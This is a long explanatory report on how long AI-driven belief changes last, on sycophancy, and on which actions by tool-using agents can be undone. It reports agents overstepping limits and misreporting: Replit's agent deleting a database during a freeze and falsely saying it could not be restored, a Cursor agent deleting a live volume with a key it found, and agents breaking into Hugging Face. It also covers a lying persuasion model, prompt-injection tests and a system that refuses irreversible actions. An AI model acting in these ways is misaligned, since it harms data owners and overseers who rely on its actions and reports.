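In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed and then had GPT-4 argue against it. Belief fell sharply, by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), the reduction had lasted when the researchers contacted participants again after about ten days and two months. The survey adds that such follow-ups are rare.

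The immediate effect has held up in later experiments. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the procedure with 2,193 people and changed one feature at a time. The effect remained when they told people the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, or replaced it with a single message written for each person. It shrank substantially only when they told the model to persuade without facts or reasoning. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the method also worked when people thought the AI was a human.

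These results suggest that people mostly respond to the arguments, whoever supplies them. Someone who accepted a claim because of its apparent evidence still has that evidence in mind after the developer withdraws the model.

Changes in political opinion seem to fade faster. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants talked to one of 19 AI models, which had been told to persuade them of a particular view on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with that view from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who'd had no such conversation. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

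The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026, the researchers recontacted people who had discussed British policy questions with an AI model or a human persuader, in most cases about ten months earlier, and 2,782 of them rated their opinions again. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but it supports the earlier finding that most of the change fades but some persists.

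Other results are less consistent:

- OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice conversations on political preferences before releasing the model in 2024, in a study with over 3,800 people. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives an effect of only 0.8% a week later.
- *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared an AI tutor with a textbook for correcting common misconceptions. The tutor did better at first, but its lead had shrunk two months later. Both groups still held fewer misconceptions than people who had received neither.
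- Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, argued against theories about two attacks on political figures within days of each attack, and later asked the same people about a different event. After one experiment, people who had talked to the AI were less suspicious about the later event. After the other, the 872 who returned were no less suspicious about it than the comparison group, although they scored 3.3 points lower on conspiracy beliefs in general.

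The delays and subjects differ too much to give a single rate of decay. But the one-month figures suggest that if a version is withdrawn after five days, much of any change in users' beliefs would remain at the rollback and for some weeks afterwards.

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and his co-authors also compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. The later version moved opinions by 3.5 points more, and its share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower. Rolling back to the August version would have made new conversations less persuasive and more accurate, but it would not have corrected the inaccurate claims that people had already accepted.

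### Actions that outlast the belief

A belief can fade after the person has already acted on it. In another of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people talked to an AI model or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI model raised donations by about 21 pence per person compared with an unrelated conversation. When the researchers offered the same people a new bonus four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect, but the charity still had the money from the first round.

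*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. It also found that a conversation's effect on people's opinions didn't predict its effect on their behaviour. A developer therefore can't assume that a version that barely shifted opinions also had little effect on behaviour.

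People may reverse some of these actions once they change their minds. They can easily cancel a subscription, and an employer may rehire someone who resigned last week. Other people may no longer agree, two months later, with a decision they can't undo.

### Why a retraction falls short

Psychologists have tested for decades whether telling people that a belief is false corrects it, often using a story about a warehouse fire. Participants read a series of short reports. An early one says that someone had carelessly stored flammable liquids in the building, and a later one says that the earlier report was wrong. The researchers then ask questions such as what could have caused the explosions.

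Many participants still mention the flammable liquids after the correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. They measure it by comparing people who read the false report and its correction, people who read only the false report, and people who never saw the report. According to the research summarised in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, a correction usually reduces people's reliance on the false report, but often not to the level of those who never read it. Some participants rely on it even though they remember the correction, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, and warning people beforehand doesn't remove the effect.

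Psychologists have two main explanations for why people keep relying on retracted information, and *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes them as rivals. One is that memory stores both the false report and the correction, and people sometimes recall only the false report. The other is that people build a mental model of what happened. A retraction removes the cause from that mental model without replacing it, and people prefer a wrong explanation to none.

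Suppose a chatbot tells a user that wheat is making him tired, and the developer later announces that some of its health answers were unreliable. The next time he feels tired after lunch, he may think of wheat before he thinks of the announcement. Even if he remembers both, he still has no other explanation for his tiredness. If the belief persists because he lacks another explanation, a message suggesting that he check his sleep would do more good than one that only withdraws the advice about wheat.

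Retracted information doesn't always keep influencing people. *Did he or didn't he?* tested whether a retracted accusation continues to damage people's opinion of the person accused. One of its three experiments found a small lasting effect and the other two found none. According to the meta-analyses summarized in the 2026 paper by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, corrections of conspiracy theories and related misinformation reliably work, but their effects are typically modest and often shrink or vanish among the most committed believers.

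### Whether a notice to users would work

A notice after a rollback would be a compensating action, like the correction to a wrong invoice. The most encouraging evidence comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In this study, a version of GPT-4o that was permitted to lie argued for a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. The researchers then told participants that the model had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the model's false claims one by one.

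In the first experiment, the misleading conversation raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The correction then lowered it by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, which used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft went from 49 to 99 and then to 10.

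This compensates for the change in belief without exactly restoring what people believed before, since those who had been unsure ended up more sceptical than they started. Nobody would mind extra scepticism about a false conspiracy theory, but it could matter more for a question where the user's original uncertainty was reasonable.

A real notice would probably do worse. These participants received the correction in the same session, before they had acted on the false belief or repeated it to friends. The researchers also knew exactly whom the model had misled and what it had told them. They showed every participant the correction, whereas many users would never open a message from a software company.

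The correction would also be harder to write. The second conversation could address specific falsehoods, for example by explaining that the trails behind aircraft are condensation. A sycophantic answer may contain nothing false. If the model called the café plan brilliant, there is no claim to check, and after a general notice that last week's answers were too agreeable, the user still wouldn't know whether hers was one of them. To be more specific, the company would have to search private conversations for bad advice, which many users would dislike.

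The company also cannot rely on affected people to come forward. The participants GPT-4o misled rated its arguments as stronger than those of a model that argued against the theory, and they trusted AI more afterward. In the experiments on British policy, people who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied to them. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings also relied on users to notice a problem.

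Another way to correct users' beliefs is to discredit the model. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people who had reason to think a chatbot was biased rated it about 0.3 standard deviations less persuasive. But that doubt could affect how they heard the arguments, whereas users who get a notice after a rollback have already accepted the model's arguments. The study's participants also became less willing to have such a conversation again, which gives a company a commercial reason to keep its notices vague.

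Prevention looks more dependable. When Costello, Pelrine and their co-authors told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by about 4.6 points instead of 11.9. Explaining a misleading technique to people before they meet it also helps, according to *Vaccination against misinformation*. OpenAI has promised to list the known limitations of each update, which could serve a similar purpose, but it didn't know about the sycophancy when it released the April version.

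A notice would still have been worth sending in April 2025. It would have taken little effort and might have reached the café owner before she signed a lease. OpenAI did something similar in its voice experiment, where after the follow-up survey it played participants recordings that argued for the opposing side. It knew who those few thousand people were and what they had heard.

### A study that would measure it

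None of the experiments above involved withdrawing a model. In most of them, researchers told a model to push people towards a chosen view in one conversation, whereas the April version of GPT-4o agreed with views that users brought to it, perhaps every day. The experiments can suggest how long a changed belief lasts and whether a correction helps, but they don't measure what users still believe after a rollback.

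A developer could measure that, though it would have to prepare before an ordinary release, because it can't ethically give people a version that it knows to be harmful. It would keep a random 1% of users on the old version for a few weeks. If it then had to withdraw the new version, it could compare four groups:

1. users who had the old version throughout;
2. users who had the new version and receive no notice until the study ends;
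3. users who had the new version and receive a general notice;
4. users who had the new version and receive a message that quotes the doubtful answer and explains what was wrong with it.

The researchers would ask each group about a decision they had discussed with the chatbot, how sure of it they were, whether they had acted on it, and whether they could still reverse it. They would ask after a week, a month and ten months. The difference between the first two groups would show which effects remained after the rollback, and the difference between the last two would show how much of that a notice undoes.

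The study would need many people, because the differences may be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, each group needs roughly 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² people. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 and the difference is 1.9 points, as in the ten-month follow-up, that is about 1,800 people per group. If only one user in ten answers the survey, the developer has to invite 18,000 per group, or 72,000 across four groups. Detecting the effect of a notice that removed only half the difference would take four times as many invitations, about 288,000, which is still fewer than one in a thousand users of a service with 500 million weekly users.

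The survey would probably miss some of the people who matter most. People whose delusions the model had encouraged may be unlikely to answer questions from the company that made it, so the researchers would also need to hear from doctors and families.

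## AI agents with tools, 2023 to 2026: which actions can be undone

The woman who left her job to open a café had to write the resignation letter herself because the chat model could only advise her. An AI agent with access to her email could have sent the letter.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that agents, which use tools to run code or send messages, for example, were working for longer without a person stepping in. A typical stretch of work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one stretch in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes, nearly double the figure from three months earlier. Anthropic notes elsewhere that an agent with less supervision has more room to misread what a user wants and act on the mistake.

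### How agents enlarge the irreversible class

The code of an ordinary release fixes in advance what the program can do, so an engineer can find the line that emails invoices and prepare a correction before anything goes wrong. Sagas also rely on this, because the designer pairs every step with a compensating action. An agent, however, chooses its steps as it works. If someone asks it to free up space on a full server, it might compress old files, delete them, or close the account of the customer who owns them. Nobody will have written a compensating action for closing the account, because that step was not expected.

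A list of an agent's tools is a limited guide to which actions can be undone, because some tools accept almost any instruction. The same database tool can read one row or delete a whole table. Waghmare and Sufi warn that even a database query that begins with SELECT, the command normally used to read data, can call a function that changes it. In their own review, an AI assistant proposed the label "no effect" for a tool that searches a web page, overlooking an option that lets the tool save a file.

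A single call can also do almost unlimited damage. The escaped-effects formula includes the number of effects per request, which engineers can usually estimate for a fixed program. But if an agent can send any command to a database, one request could delete the whole database. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks during a canary release and deletes 2 million customer records in one of them. That is an average of 200 records per task, but the other 9,999 tasks deleted none, and a canary that ended before that task would have found nothing wrong.

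Rollback can fully undo a change only if no one outside the company has seen or acted on it. Many agent tools send messages, publish pages or pay suppliers, so outsiders often see or act on the change within a second of the call.

Agents may also be able to delete the backups needed for recovery, because they often run with their users' access rights. A bug in a billing program is unlikely to delete backups, because the program contains no code for doing so, but an agent trying to free up space may delete a folder of old backups. Keeping the backups under a separate account that the agent can't use prevents this, but someone has to set that up beforehand.

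Rolling back the agent's model closes none of these gaps. The older model has the same tools and permissions, though it may use them differently. To stop the damage immediately, an operator has to revoke the agent's access.

### Penalising side effects in reinforcement learning

Researchers worked on a simpler version of this problem before language models had tools. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, so it has no reason to avoid damage that the reward leaves out. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a room quickly and would break a vase on the shortest route. A rule against all irreversible actions would protect the vase, but it would also stop an agent from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

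They therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward at each step:

reward − β × d

Here d measures how far the agent has moved the world from some baseline, and β sets how much that matters. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase, which takes a little longer, but still breaks the eggs because the reward for the omelette is large.

The simplest choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. After any irreversible action it can't, so the penalty is already at its maximum and breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and her co-authors proposed relative reachability instead, which counts the states that the agent can no longer reach:

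d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s in S, the set of all possible states. R(x; s) is how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. States that have become easier to reach add nothing to the sum.

Suppose a room holds three vases, which the agent can break but not mend. Each is either intact or broken, so the agent can reach eight possible states at the start. Once it breaks a vase, it can reach only the four states in which that vase is broken. The penalty is the fraction of the original states that the agent can no longer reach, so it is 4/8, or 0.5, after one broken vase, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. The third vase adds only 0.125, although its owner would presumably mind losing it as much as the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, with the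 weights learned from human feedback.

The baseline for measuring side effects matters as much as the measure. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one test, agents with this baseline took a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the agent instead compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it has a reason to undo its own useful work. One agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back because the vase would have broken without the agent. The solution was to compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, and to follow both cases forward to catch delayed effects. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided the bad behaviour in all three small grid worlds in the main test.

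Krakovna and colleagues say the exact calculation is impractical beyond such grid worlds, because it needs the reachability between every pair of states and a simulator of what happens if the agent does nothing. An agent that sends email has a further problem, because the relevant states include what the recipients know. Recent work on language-model agents mostly labels actions instead of measuring states.

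### Four classes and a limit on flexibility

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, studied what happens when a user changes their mind while an agent is working. They sort actions into four classes:

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Doesn't change the outside world | Reading a file |
| Reversible | A second action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
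| Compensable | No exact inverse, but a further action leaves an acceptable state | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". Suppose an agent is organising an indoor dinner and the user decides on an outdoor barbecue instead. The agent's research doesn't need to be undone, and it can easily delete its draft budget. If it has emailed a proposal for the dinner, it has to send a correction. If it has made a nonrefundable payment, the user can't have everything they now want.

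The proof takes one line per class because each result follows directly from the definition. The conclusion is still useful because developers can see from it where improvement is possible. A better model can't unsend an email, but a developer can add a way to cancel a booking or put payments last, as Gray did with real actions.

Zhai and colleagues also propose a rule for handling a change in instructions. The agent finds its earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction, undoes or compensates for that action and everything after it, and continues from there. They prove that this is the cheapest method among those that return to a single earlier point, but it may not be the cheapest overall. Suppose an agent emails a proposal with the wrong date and then books a flight that is still correct. Under the rule, the agent would also cancel the flight, perhaps for a fee, even though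 sending a corrected email would have been enough.

They tested the rule in three simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps each. In each run, the user's change contradicted something the agent had already done, and another AI model scored the result from 1 to 5. Averages for the main model, DeepSeek-V3, were as follows:

| Response to the change | Quality | Steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Agent had the new instruction from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
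| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Return to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Continue with the new instruction, undoing nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 |

The rule did about as well as starting again and discarded far less work. The saving was large partly because the change arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, so the rule usually had to go back only one step. When the researchers used a scripted stand-in for the model and varied the timing, the rule discarded 2.1 steps on average when the change came latest, against 7.7 for starting again.

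### Problems with the definitions

"Idempotent" is a poor name for actions that change nothing. Zhai and colleagues give the usual formula for it, exec(a) ∘ exec(a) ≡ exec(a), but as with payment requests, that only means the action is safe to repeat. Deleting a file satisfies the formula, since a second deletion finds nothing left to delete, yet the first may be irreversible. A developer who used the formula to label tools would put deletion in the class that never needs undoing. Setting a flag, the paper's own example of a reversible action, also fits the formula. The formula for an action that changes nothing is exec(a) ≡ id, where id means leaving the world as it was.

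The reversible class has a similar weakness, because whether an action is reversible can depend on the state of the system when the agent takes it. A fixed label for each tool can't show this. Unsetting a flag restores the earlier state only if the flag was unset to begin with, and deleting a newly created file does so only if the agent didn't overwrite an older file with the same name.

Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of a task's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They argue that if the ratio is ρ, at least (1 − ρ) × n of an agent's n actions will cause an unavoidable loss if the user changes their mind. That would follow if the agent used all its tools equally often, but few agents do. An agent with a search tool, a file reader, a notepad and an email tool has a ratio of 0.75, so the formula gives at least 25%. If only one of its 100 calls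 sends an email, the actual share is 1%.

The paper's event-planning task doesn't fit the claim either. Eight of the plan's 15 steps are idempotent or reversible, so at most seven could be costly. The lowest ratio tested, 0.25, would require at least 11 costly steps.

The experiments support a weaker version of the idea. When every tool was idempotent or reversible, an agent following the rule scored 0.19 points below one that had the new instruction from the start. When 75%, 50% and 25% of the tools were, the gap was 0.77, 0.68 and 0.44 points. Changes were harder to absorb when some tools were neither, but the gap didn't steadily widen as the share of those tools grew. At 50% and 25%, an agent that undid nothing scored as well as one that followed the rule, or slightly better.

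### Five classes and a catalogue of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi's scheme has five classes. It separates effects that are hard to recover from effects that are irreversible, and suggests how much freedom an agent should have with each:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect on the outside world | Act without asking |
| R1 | Exactly restorable | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable at a limited, known cost | Ask, or spend from an agreed budget |
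| R3 | Hard to recover, for example because another person has to help | Ask each time |
| R4 | Irreversible, including any disclosure to outsiders | Never act alone |

An action belongs to the highest class that any of its effects falls into. The software assigns R4 to any tool it doesn't recognise, unless a trusted source has described the tool. Rules can lower the class for particular uses, such as a simple read through a database tool that could also delete data. A saved copy can lower the class too, but only if the system has confirmed the copy before the agent acts, and never for a disclosure.

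Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. They drafted these labels with AI assistance, and the labels are not final.

MCP has its own optional labels for whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy something and whether it deals with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these into their classes and found that they differed from the draft for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. The MCP labels can't mark an action as compensable, so a refundable booking looks much like a non-refundable one.

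### How reliable the labels are

Sufi, one of the two authors, then reviewed 150 of the tools, 148 of which received a rating. For all but nine of those 148, Sufi approved ratings proposed by an AI system in batches, so this was not an independent check. Even so, the ratings matched the catalogue for only 75 tools (50.7%). They were higher for 67 and lower for six.

The disagreement was mostly about the middle of the scale. The review and the catalogue matched on 58 of the 68 tools in R0 and R4, but on only 17 of the 80 in the other three classes. The catalogue called 31 tools exactly restorable, and Sufi put only one of them in that class. People apparently agree much more easily on which actions are harmless or can't be undone than on which ones a refund or a saved copy will repair.

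The 50.7% match rate also understates agreement across the catalogue, because Waghmare and Sufi deliberately sampled every class, while most tools are in R0. If the match rate within each class held for all 536 tools, about 74% of the labels would match, and the share of irreversible tools would rise from 21.5% to about 31%. Neither set of labels is known to be right, so the catalogue is better evidence that a large minority of tools can take irreversible actions than of the exact proportion.

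### Undo commands that don't quite undo

Waghmare and Sufi also tested some of the recovery methods. In the file tests, a merge preserved a paragraph that a colleague had added later. When the colleague had changed the same line as the agent, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

Undoing a change to a database could also erase later work. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo step deleted the table along with the new row. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a test that compared only those two states would have passed.

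The catalogue rated saving a version in Git, a system that keeps the history of a project's files, as exactly restorable. The usual undo command worked in ordinary cases. But if the agent had saved the version while merging two lines of work, the command restored the files and lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. The rating was wrong in that case, which could not be identified from the tool's name.

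Closing a browser tab was even less predictable. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored unsaved text in a richer editor. The tests were small and used artificial documents, so they can't show how often such failures happen. But they show that developers should test an undo command under realistic conditions before letting an agent rely on it.

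Labels can also make an action seem harder to undo than it is. The catalogue put a tool for changing database records in R4, because the change takes effect immediately and a later rollback command has nothing to cancel. But when the researchers had saved the old values, they could restore them in every test where nobody had since changed the same record.

### Does the classification reduce interruptions?

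With a finer classification, an agent should be able to do more without asking, since it could skip approval for any restorable action. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The runs came from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in something the agent reads). The researchers counted how often the recorded calls would have needed a person's approval under different rules.

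A simple rule requiring approval before every action that writes something would have produced 1,895 approval requests in the 1,209 runs without an attack, compared with 1,904 under the new scheme. The two totals were identical in the airline, retail and telecom tasks, probably because customer service consists largely of bookings, refunds and account changes, which can rarely be undone exactly. Of the 770 attack-free runs in which the agent succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an approval request under the new scheme, compared with 118 under the simple rule.

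The scheme did better on attacks. The researchers could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action, and the scheme would have asked about that action in all 29, while the simple rule would have asked in 18. This advantage came entirely from assuming that after an agent has read private data, visiting a web page might leak it. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, the scheme's figure fell to 18. The assumption is sensible, since an agent can put private data into the address it requests. But the benefit came from tracking what the agent had read, which a simple read/write rule could also do.

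Nobody was asked for approval in these runs, so the replay can't show whether people would have refused the attacks or approved them out of habit.

### Refusing whatever can't be undone

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for a sequence of calls that would undo the agent's proposed action, and refuses the action if it can't find a good enough sequence. The system sorts tools into five tiers, from those with an exact inverse, through those whose effects can be partly compensated for, to those that affect outsiders. It scores each undo step from 0 to 1 and gives the whole sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step.

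Suppose an agent wants to change an address and book a flight. A person has defined an inverse for the address change, with a confidence of 0.95. The flight can be cancelled, also with a confidence of 0.95, but the cancellation fee lowers its score by a fifth, to 0.76. The sequence scores 0.76, the lower of the two, and the system refuses it because it requires 0.80.

Kang and colleagues tested this on six models in three kinds of customer-service task, and it raised the average task score in eight of the 18 model-task combinations. Four weaker models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 points on airline tasks. Stronger models mostly did worse, and one fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks. The results don't establish why, but a plausible explanation is that a capable agent was often right to take the irreversible action, because the customer had asked for it. Krakovna and colleagues object that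 absolute rules against irreversible actions also forbid the ones a task requires, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, and that objection seems to apply here.

The task score measures whether the agent did the job and doesn't directly measure prevented harm. A company might accept fewer completed bookings to get fewer wrong ones, but this experiment can't show how good that trade is.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

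A catalogue of tools doesn't show how often agents use each one. The best public evidence on usage is Anthropic's February 2026 report on 998,481 tool calls, sampled from customers who build on its models. It found that about 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. It estimated that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and that 73% involved a person in some way, though the labelling tended to overstate human involvement.

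The 0.8% figure has several weaknesses:

- Claude assigned the labels, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's staff couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand.
- The sample mixes real work with tests and simulations. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered ever took place.
- Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where agents mostly read and edit files.
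- The sample covers one company's models, in late 2025 and early 2026.

Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Suppose a coding agent makes 990 calls, one of them irreversible, and an email agent makes ten, seven of them irreversible. Eight of their 1,000 calls, or 0.8%, are irreversible, but the average of the two agents' rates is about 35%. Anthropic said it planned to extend the analysis over time, which matters because agents are spreading from programming into sales, finance and customer service.

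### From one call to a whole task

A rate of 0.8% per call sounds low, but an agent may make a hundred calls in one task. If every call had the same independent chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one in 100 calls would be

1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55

or about 55%. For ten calls it would be about 8%, and for 500 about 98%.

Calls in the same task are probably not independent, though, because they share a purpose and a set of tools. A coding agent without an email tool may never take an irreversible action, while an agent that answers customers takes one with every reply. An average of 0.8 irreversible calls per 100-call task could mean that 80% of tasks contain one such call each, or that 2% of tasks send 40 emails each and the other 98% contain no irreversible calls. Anthropic can't tell which pattern is closer to the truth, because it has no reliable way to link its customers'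 separate calls into sessions.

An irreversible call is not necessarily a mistake. Most emails to customers are presumably ones the company wanted to send. If one irreversible call in 100 were wrong, and calls were independent, about 0.8% of 100-call tasks would include an irreversible mistake. A company that ran 1,000 such tasks a day would have about eight of these mistakes daily. Nobody has measured the error rate across ordinary use, and it probably varies widely with the task.

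### Why 0.8% and 21.5% are compatible

Anthropic's 0.8% is a share of calls, while Waghmare and Sufi's 21.5% is a share of tools. Suppose an agent has five tools, and only the one that sends email takes actions that can't be undone. That tool is 20% of the agent's tools, but if the agent makes 250 calls and two of them send email, only 0.8% of its calls are irreversible.

The two studies also labelled different things. Waghmare and Sufi usually labelled a tool by the worst it could do, so a database tool that can delete records is in R4 even if an agent only uses it to correct spellings. Anthropic's labels describe what each call appeared to do. The tools differ too, because the catalogue covers 20 chosen servers, while Anthropic's customers can connect their agents to anything.

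The share of calls is more useful for estimating how much irreversible work a company should normally expect to check each day. The list of tools is a better guide to what could go wrong, because an attacker who takes control of an agent through prompt injection can use any tool the agent has, however rarely the agent needed it before.

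## Damage done by agents, 2025 to 2026: deleted data and other people's systems

In the best-known cases of damage by agents from 2025 and 2026, some agents deleted their own operator's data while trying to fix something else, and others got into the systems of unrelated organisations during training or testing. No attacker had taken control of the agents. Operators could often restore what an agent had deleted from their own systems, but only the owner of an outside system could repair damage to it, and the owner often didn't know about the damage.

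### Replit: a false report that the data was gone

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database that held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The database's owner, Jason Lemkin, said the system was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, meant to prevent any change to live data. The agent could evidently still make changes.

The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, although Replit did so from a checkpoint. A language model can make such a claim without checking any backups, and an owner who believes it may lose the data permanently. If Lemkin had started again with an empty database, the checkpoint might have expired before anyone used it. After a deletion, the owner should ask the company that runs the storage, which may have copies even if the agent reports that the data is lost.

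### PocketOS: one request, nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test copy of that software. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which is a disk rented from a cloud provider, here Railway. It used a key it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held PocketOS's live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

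The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. Jacobs quotes the message at length in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

Railway's design contributed more to the outcome. If a person deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer could cancel during that time. Railway did not apply this delay when a program sent the same request directly.

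PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the backups were on the same volume and disappeared with it. The newest copy he could find was three months old. He spent hours with his customers rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Those records survived because they were on other companies' computers, where the agent couldn't delete them. For the same reason, rolling back the software that sent a confirmation email doesn't take the email back.

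### What PocketOS got back

Reports differ on whether PocketOS recovered everything. Jacobs treats the most recent three months of data as permanently lost, and Techzine also reports that PocketOS couldn't fully recover them. Both accounts match the situation in the first days after the deletion, when Crane had only the old backup.

On April 27, however, Crane wrote that Railway's chief executive had told him the company had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces the message. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer has "all their data" again. The provider and the customer agree that the data was recovered, so that isn't in doubt. Only Railway claims that nothing was missing, though Crane had good reason to object if that was wrong.

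Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used to restore PocketOS's data. The most likely source is the "disaster backups" that Railway keeps at another site for every customer, in case of events such as a data center fire. But he also says the deletion made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable, so those may still have existed.

The restoration came on Monday, about three days after the deletion. That was too late to help people who had arrived on Saturday to collect a car, when some rental companies could not find their records. PocketOS presumably also had to combine the old records with bookings that the rental companies had taken by hand since Friday. GitHub had to do similar work in 2018, when each coast's databases held data that the other's lacked.

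Railway has since given programs the same 48-hour delay as people, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. Two days may not be long enough, because if an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed. The delay also covers only some ways of losing data. In May 2026, a customer asked for help on Railway's forum after replacing a volume by accident (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). They were told that the 48-hour period applies to deleted volumes but not to wiped ones.

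### A television season and a disputed cause

In October 2026, the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from November 22 to an unspecified date in 2027, because the finished edit had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season.

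TV4 disputes this. The Insider's Russian-language report, *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, gives the channel's statements in order. TV4 first said it knew nothing about any involvement of AI. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said the cause wasn't an AI agent "acting on its own". Later, TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, not AI. If an employee had told an agent to delete the wrong folder, that would fit the second statement but not the third. The cause remains unconfirmed, so the case can't count as evidence of what agents do.

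The case is still a useful example of a failed backup, whoever deleted the files. Lindqvist said that Mastiff's backup system hadn't worked, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can make the season again, but it lost the editors' work, which one of Aftonbladet's sources put at several hundred working days. Brown and Patterson's e-mail store could repeat a day of users' actions because it had recorded each one. Mastiff has only the footage, so its editors will have to make all their decisions again.

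Replit and PocketOS recovered because a complete copy existed where the deletion couldn't reach it. PocketOS was using one of the strongest coding models available, and Crane had given it written safety rules, but neither helped once the data was gone. These few cases can't show how often owners recover, because quickly reversed deletions rarely make the news. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* mentions other cases, including a Google agent that wiped a user's hard drive.

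### Hugging Face, July 2026

When an agent changes another organisation's system, the developer has neither the records nor the authority to restore it. OpenAI was in this position after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

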